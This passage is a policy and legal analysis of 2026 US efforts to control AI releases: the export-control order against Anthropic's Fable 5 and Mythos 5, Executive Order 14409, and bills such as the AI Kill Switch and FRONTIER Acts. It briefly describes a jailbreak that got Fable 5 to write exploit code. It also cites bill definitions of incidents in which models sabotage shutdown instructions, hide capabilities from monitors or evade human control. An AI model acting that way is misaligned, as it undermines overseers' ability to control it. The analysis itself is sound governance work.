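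A chief executive can sign a request for release and remain responsible for it even when a committee must separately agree. This answers another argument against review committees, which is that someone must be responsible. If a committee of seven approves a harmful release on its own, each member can blame the others more easily than a chief executive who signed the decision could.

The main difficulty is the executive's own interests. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion and carry a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the release does more harm than good on average unless its users gain more than $1 billion. But if the company has only $50 billion with which to pay damages, it can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion, and its owners still expect to profit. An honest executive may refuse because of the $2 billion in expected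 harm, even though her shareholders would gain from the release.

The need for speed is a reason to let executives decide alone mainly when the decision is to stop a model. If agents break out of a test at night, any senior engineer on duty should be able to shut them down without waiting for a committee to meet. A release can usually wait a few days. A company could therefore let its managers stop a model on their own authority but require the board committee's consent to release it or to restart it after a serious incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI's committee would have had to vote before the largest training run resumed on 28 August.

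## How the US government controlled AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, one of which the company had released to the public that week. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this by letter, under a law Congress wrote to regulate exports. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that invited AI companies to let the government test their models early and disclaimed any plan to license them. Here the executive wanted to block a product, so the developer needed protection.

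### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 is a version with safeguards that block such work, so that Anthropic could offer it to everyone. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June to warn that people could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hold it back.

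The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received on Friday. Officials said they spent hours asking the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

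Bloomberg obtained the letter, which News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes. Until further notice, and under threat of civil and criminal penalties, Anthropic needed a separate licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

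Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are compatible because he named a category of risk that the law recognises but didn't describe the evidence for it.

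### The dispute over the danger

Most of the government's explanation came from officials talking to reporters. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that he also denied any connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, had looked at Amazon's findings. Other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the president's recent order on AI. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*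 reported a further concern that China might obtain Mythos and copy it.

Each of these reasons would require a different remedy. Anthropic could address a jailbreak with a better filter and limit Chinese access with stricter customer checks, but neither would help if the real complaint was that the company had been uncooperative. Without written reasons, outsiders could not tell which problem Anthropic had to solve.

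Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before release, the government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

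More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is hostile to the administration, but it accepted that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

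Part of this dispute was factual, and testers could have checked it, probably within days, by giving Amazon's task to several other models and comparing the results. If the others did as well, withdrawing Fable alone would have protected nobody. If Fable did better, officials still had to decide whether the extra risk outweighed its value to users, including those who defend computer systems. That was a policy choice, and the administration had a fair claim to make it. Because one office both judged the facts and made the policy choice in private, nobody outside could tell whether it had got the facts wrong or had chosen to accept less risk.

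### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and restore access for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The permission worked like a waiver with no end date and no stated conditions for joining the list. Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, presumably because it was for the general public, whereas Lutnick could name a limited group of Mythos users.

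He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. His letter recorded three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic separately announced that it would give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

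Nobody has published the standard that Anthropic had to meet. The 99% figure may have been the government's requirement, or only the best Anthropic could do in two weeks. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of safeguards he had treated as inadequate. They may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but a neutral decision-maker would have had to ask the testers for their assessment.

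Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the withdrawn requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out.

### What an "is informed" letter does

Export rules usually apply to a type of product, a destination or a listed buyer. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it published a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Bureau can send a letter quickly and without warning the buyers. The chip letters concerned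 specific buyers, though, whereas Lutnick's applied to every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions he cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision fits a sale to a Chinese defence laboratory much better than an accountant's use of Fable in Toronto.

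Both provisions also apply only to exports. A user abroad who queries a model receives its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

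The government's best reply may be that a rival can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival then gets some of the technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unlikely to persuade a court. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, whatever their answers contained.

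### Hearings, courts and the committees for export disputes

The government may be able to rely on even a weak legal argument if nobody can challenge it in time. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from the main protections of the Administrative Procedure Act. These protections include public rule making, formal hearings, ordinary court review, the separation of functions and the ban on private contacts about a formal case. The 1979 export statute already shielded Commerce's decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and according to the National Academies it was the only major export control statute to do so.

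Anthropic therefore had no right under the Administrative Procedure Act to see the evidence, answer it before an impartial official, or ask a judge whether the order was arbitrary. Judge Korman could set aside Secretary Sebelius's decision on Plan B because the Act let him review whether it was arbitrary. The export statute makes exceptions for civil penalties, which Commerce may impose only after a hearing on the record. So Anthropic could have got a hearing by defying the order, but it would have risked criminal prosecution.

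Despite the exemption, US judges will usually hear a claim that an official broke the Constitution or acted without any authority from Congress. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. An official who can impose and lift a restriction within three weeks may never have to defend it in court.

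The government has a procedure for disputes about export licences, but it mainly serves government departments. Commerce normally shares an application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, if they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair comes from Commerce and usually decides after hearing the others. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The committee of assistant secretaries and the board both decide by majority vote. In 2018 Congress allowed the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including emerging technology, and Lutnick classified the two models as emerging technology.

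These committees probably played no part in June. They deal with disputes over licence applications, and Lutnick restored access by lifting the requirement to apply. If Anthropic had applied and the departments had disagreed, the Defense Department might have appealed an approval, or the Energy Department might have appealed a refusal. Anthropic could not have appealed to the committees. A refused applicant appeals to an under secretary of Commerce, who in this case would have had to overrule the Secretary.

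### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The order that officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour was ten days old and voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several departments 60 days to develop a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. The 30 days run only until those partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer.

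The order formalised an existing arrangement. According to EY, the administration had announced on 5 May that several developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. A later section preserves the powers that departments already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports, so Lutnick's action within two weeks of the order did not breach the disclaimer. A company that relied on the disclaimer could not enforce it anyway, because the order gives nobody a right to sue.

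OpenAI was the next company to deal with the government over a release. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this limit. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

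Lee argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the government was now treating other companies as it had treated Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer knows what happened to the one that refused. It also worries that officials could secretly give early access to one party's national committee and not the other's, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that they have done either.

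The critics are right that OpenAI had a strong reason to comply, although it could legally have refused and the delay to the wider launch was about two weeks. "Licensing" is in one way too generous a description, because a proper licensing law usually specifies what an applicant must show and entitles it to a decision. OpenAI got an informal request, with no published standard for ending the restriction.

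The framework meant to replace such requests met its deadline in early August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and may not know whether they apply to its model.

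The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable before its release.

### Who speaks for the government now

By December the government's public statements on AI came mostly from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that he would also lead a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president.

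In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that developers are responsible when their agents break into websites, and that the new task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He also says he doesn't want to hold back companies' new developments. Under its reported charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force is to study both standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. The vice president and the defence secretary are members, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair.

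The White House has released little detail about the force, whose reported job is to recommend policy. Clayton has not publicly received the power to approve or block a model. Lutnick's department administers export controls, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. A developer asking whether it may release a model could get different answers from Clayton, Lutnick and the NSA's director.

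On 3 December, task force officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for auditors and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) doesn't mention the testing framework, so it is unclear whether the administration still treats the accord and the framework as separate programmes.

### The five questions

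| Question | The export order | Executive Order 14409 and its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must the decision come before the reviewer? | No. Commerce chose one company after it had released its model. | No. Developers choose whether to take part. |
| Does a refusal bind? | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties. An approval doesn't, since Commerce can restore the requirement. | Not in law, though OpenAI did as officials asked before the framework was finished. |
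| Who can change the criteria? | The Secretary, who published none. | The NSA's director sets the threshold, and the test is secret. |
| Who appoints, removes and funds the reviewers? | The president appoints the Secretary and can dismiss him. CAISI's testers work in the Secretary's department. | The NSA's director also serves at the president's pleasure. |
| Can outsiders see and contest an override? | The letters became public through the press. Ordinary hearings and most court review are unavailable. | The framework is unpublished, and the order creates no enforceable rights. |

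On nearly every question, the export order fails a developer that wants fair treatment. Its one strength is the power to issue a binding refusal, and the executive holds that power. The voluntary framework gives little protection to anyone, because it doesn't require companies to submit dangerous models or give them a right to release safe ones.

### Whether speed and secrecy justify it

The administration's defenders can point out that attackers may use a new hacking tool within hours. Jassy called on a Thursday and Lutnick acted on the Friday. A hearing the following week might have come too late, and a public explanation of the jailbreak would have taught people how to use it. If officials knew something about Chinese access, explaining their decision could have revealed their sources. Stopping the model by mistake would deprive customers of a product for a while, but waiting when the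 threat was real might do permanent damage. These are good reasons to let one official stop a model for a few days on incomplete evidence.

The argument is much weaker for the other two weeks. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order. A small panel of specialists with security clearances could have joined them, compared Fable with its rivals, and written down what Anthropic had to fix. Anthropic needed to see that document, even if the public didn't, because it could hardly repair a fault that officials would not describe. Similarly, the government can keep the questions on a hacking test secret while disclosing who takes the test, how long it lasts and who decides whether a model has passed. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could later publish a control based on technical features, which would treat every developer alike.

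A neutral decider was especially important in this case because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. One official explained the June order to Axios by saying, "They screwed us." That doesn't prove the order was a punishment, since officials can dislike a company and still be right about its product. But when the same people bring the complaint, judge it and set the terms for ending it, outsiders have trouble telling an honest decision from a vindictive one.

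Lutnick faces the same problem over chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an inquiry by House Democrats into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his export decisions. The inquiry is not a finding against him. But if he acted properly, he has no independent ruling that shows it, so secrecy can hurt the official as well as the company.

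Acting quickly also helped only because Anthropic ran Fable on its own servers and could switch it off. A letter sent the day after a developer publishes a model's weights would come too late. It may also be unlawful, because the export rules exempt software already distributed widely. The government would have to finish reviewing open-weight models before release, when it has more time for a hearing.

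## Choosing who may block an AI release

Howard Lutnick could stop Fable 5 without a hearing because he used an export law that exempts such orders from the usual procedures. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed laws meant for AI. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and any bill still pending on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse. The proposals agree that the government should be able to stop a sufficiently dangerous model, but differ over whether a cabinet secretary, an intelligence agency, a board or a judge should decide.

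### Bills that give the decision to a department

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides a capability from a monitoring system, or behaves in an unintended way that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

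The bill would let the Secretary stop a system that has already gone wrong. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", so a test showing that a model could attack power stations would not let the Secretary act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. There may be another gap, because the bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law would not cover a new model at first, unless the Secretary used the power to redefine these terms by rule.

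Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted a vote before January.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs. He could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. An order would go through these stages:

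1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has to show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order, but he can choose the hearing officer.
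3. The Secretary issues a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and he needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must also describe what would end it. Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. But the bill would let a court review a provisional order during its 45 days only if the developer raised a constitutional claim, so a judge probably would not have reviewed Lutnick's 18-day order under it either.

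#### What counts as dangerous enough

The bill's threshold depends on how many people one incident could harm and very little on how likely the incident is. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 40% chance of contributing to one that kills 40. The expected deaths are 1.2 and 16, yet only the first can meet the threshold. A model that helped thousands of criminals steal a total of $1 billion in small frauds would also miss the threshold, because no single incident would be large enough.

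"Imminent" may be weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk has to be present, but the disaster itself might not have to be. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help someone build a weapon next year presents that risk today, though a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

The definition also doesn't settle the main factual dispute over Fable 5. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, so it could have argued that the help was already available. But a separate exclusion, for information that people can get elsewhere, doesn't count other AI models as a source. Lutnick could have cited that exclusion to argue that the existence of equally capable models was no defence.

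#### The evaluators

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months, so the law would not require a report before each release. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

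Unlike the Secretary, the evaluator judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This division of work is odd because the bill gives a private firm the policy choice of weighing benefits against deaths, while a politician decides the more factual question of how large an incident could be.

An evaluator can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the warning. This gives it a reason to report every doubt to the government, but the developer is its client and can hire another evaluator. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's auditors on whether evaluators remain independent of the AI industry.

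The bill requires a developer to explain how it will respond to the evaluator's recommendations, but largely leaves the question of when the developer must carry them out to later regulations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly observed that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the bill's four kinds of reportable safety incident need not involve harm.

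Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Neither change would affect who can stop a model. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by 1 December, but Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan may be able to advance it without him.

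### Review before release

The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine powerful models before their release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would give the agency access to each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

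Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has both, and a review before release would also work for open-weight models. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and Congress had little time left to consider it.

The rule for missed deadlines stops an executive from blocking a product by never deciding on it. But it also lets an executive who wants a launch allow it without signing anything, because the NSA's director, whom the president can fire, could let the deadline pass. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring the director to report any unfinished review to Congress before the deadline, along with the testers' findings so far.

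US merger law sets a similar deadline. Companies planning a large merger usually notify the government and wait 30 days. They may then complete the merger unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. This works reasonably well for mergers partly because a judge can sometimes break up a merged company later.

A board of several members would be harder for one official to control. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board in September 2026. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises an earlier proposal, which lapsed, to create a federal AI Safety Review Office and prohibit developers from deploying risky models.

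Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would pause advanced AI development until Congress established an agency to protect the public. Because the pause would be the default, legislators who wanted to stop development permanently could do so by voting against the agency.

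### Going to court before or after a block

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, wrote in September that developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not yet decided how much power the government would get and had published no text. By late October the proposal had not advanced, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried.

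Anthropic's draft would require the government to get a judge's order before stopping a model. According to Business Today, relaying a Politico report, the draft's danger threshold is more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, much the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, since neither it nor any other federal agency could halt the model on its own.

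Anthropic stands to gain from this arrangement. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, so another sudden withdrawal like the one in June could be very costly. The high threshold would also protect it from most intervention. The draft does impose duties on Anthropic, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and a company that has been through such an order may know what went wrong with it. But the draft's merit depends on how it would work, including when Anthropic's interests differ from the public's.

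In an October letter to California's governor, Anthropic recommended letting officials ask a court to block a model if a review finds that it poses "a serious risk". That standard could cover much more than an imminent disaster with 50 victims. The company also opposed mandatory kill switches for whole models and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

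Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator the following year.

### Europe and the states

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Developers don't need its permission before a release, but it can tell them to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

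The European Commission selects a panel of independent scientists, who can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert. A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul one of the Commission's decisions, though the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), one of those courts held that an institution that rejects its scientists' opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had banned an antibiotic in animal feed although a scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban. A developer could use the rule on reasons if the Commission withdrew a model that the panel considered safe, but it might not get a quick judgment, since Pfizer's took more than three years.

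Some US state measures rely on private auditors, including SB 315, which Illinois enacted in 2026. In California, the first version of SB 813 in 2025 would have let private bodies certify models, giving developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, to which the public could report misconduct. An auditor's finding doesn't stop a release unless a law gives it that effect. Still, a company that ignores a bad audit may find it harder to defend itself in court.

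The federal bills could remove this second check. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) named laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's November revision would displace only weaker state laws, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. One national standard would save developers money, but it would leave the public more dependent on one administration's willingness to act.

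| Proposal or law | Who decides | Ground for a block | Speed | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | At once, with no end date | The Secretary or an appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At once, for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The Secretary at any stage, or a court after a final order |
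| American AI Security Act | NSA | Dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities | 30 to 60 days, before release | A missed deadline frees the developer |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government | The model is unsafe | Not settled | A federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Much the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, for three kinds of danger | As fast as the judge rules | Presumably a higher court |
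| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | After ten working days, or faster if urgent | The Commission or the EU's courts |

### When the evaluator objects and the executive wants a launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March its evaluator reports that the model can break into the control systems of several electricity companies without human help, and that an attack could easily kill more than 50 people. The president and the Commerce Secretary want the launch to go ahead.

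Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the danger to the Secretary by 13 March. The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. If the warning comes in a supplemental report, the developer has until 17 March to describe its response, and the evaluator then has up to seven days to give an opinion on it, which could be four days after the release. The developer must publish a redacted copy of its regular assessments but not of supplemental reports, and the Secretary must tell Congress about orders he issues but not about warnings he ignores. State attorneys general who have opted in would receive the report and could raise the alarm or sue the developer for breaking the rules on evaluation, but they couldn't issue an emergency order.

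A federal safety board's power to block a release depends on what happens if the board doesn't act. If a release needs the board's approval, the president gains nothing on 20 March by dismissing members who object, because a board without enough members to vote can't approve anything. He has to find replacements who will approve the release. But if developers may release unless the board acts, dismissing a few members could prevent it from acting in time.

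Anthropic's draft produces almost the same result as the FRONTIER Act. The judge can suspend the model only if Commerce asks, and Commerce doesn't want to. The judge's independence makes no difference, because the case never reaches the court.

The remedy is to let somebody other than the executive start the process. Congress could allow a state attorney general to ask for the suspension, since a state whose power stations were at risk would have a good claim to be heard. Alternatively, an evaluator's warning could automatically delay the release for ten working days. The Secretary could lift the hold early, but only through a signed decision that put the reasons on record. This power would also make the hold easier to defend in court, because judges are wary of private bodies that use government power without an official's control.

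### When the evaluator finds no danger and the executive wants a block

Suppose the evaluator's report of 10 March finds no such capability, and the administration wants to stop the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to agree with the evaluator, or even with his own under secretary for AI security. He could issue a provisional order that day. If his department has published methods for testing this kind of danger, he must apply them before making the finding for a final order, but not before issuing a provisional one. The evaluator's report would help the developer at the hearing, but the hearing officer could be from the Secretary's own department, and the developer might not reach a judge until late April.

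To block a release through a board, the administration would at least need a majority of members to agree. But if every release requires the board's approval, the president could block one by dismissing enough members that the board can't vote. The approval requirement that prevents a reckless launch can therefore also help an executive punish a company, unless applications are approved automatically when the board misses a deadline.

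The developer does best under Anthropic's draft. Commerce would have to present evidence, the evaluator could testify, and the judge would have no reason to accept an unexplained claim. If the danger looked real and urgent, the judge could issue a temporary order within hours. Under ordinary federal court rules, an order made without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period. That should be enough time to run Amazon's jailbreak on several rival models.

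An executive who can't meet the conditions of one law may act under another. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the Act's restriction didn't apply. Anthropic's draft, as reported, prohibits other agencies from halting a model, but Lutnick's order formally only required licences for foreign users. To prevent a repeat, a clause would have to mention export licences.

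### Legal limits on boards, fines and judges

#### A protected board

Before *Slaughter*, Congress could have given the members of a safety board long terms and protection from dismissal. Now the president can probably dismiss the members of any federal board whose refusals bind companies. Federal judges with life tenure are the only federal officials who can bind a company and whom the president clearly cannot remove. This is the best argument for using a court, and it does not depend on judges' knowledge of AI.

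The Constitution also limits those judges to deciding legal disputes, so Congress can't ask them to run a licensing programme. In *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930), the Supreme Court refused to review a lower court's decision about a radio licence because that court had been acting as a higher administrative agency, exercising the same kind of judgement as the Commission. Congress could ask a judge to decide whether a model meets a defined threshold, but a law asking the judge to decide which releases serve the public interest would be much harder to defend. A court therefore needs clear release criteria for constitutional as well as practical reasons.

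#### Fines without a jury

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits how a department can punish a company that disobeys it. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, held a hearing before one of its own administrative law judges, and ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they had a right to a jury, because courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish, and the charge closely resembled the fraud claims those courts had long heard.

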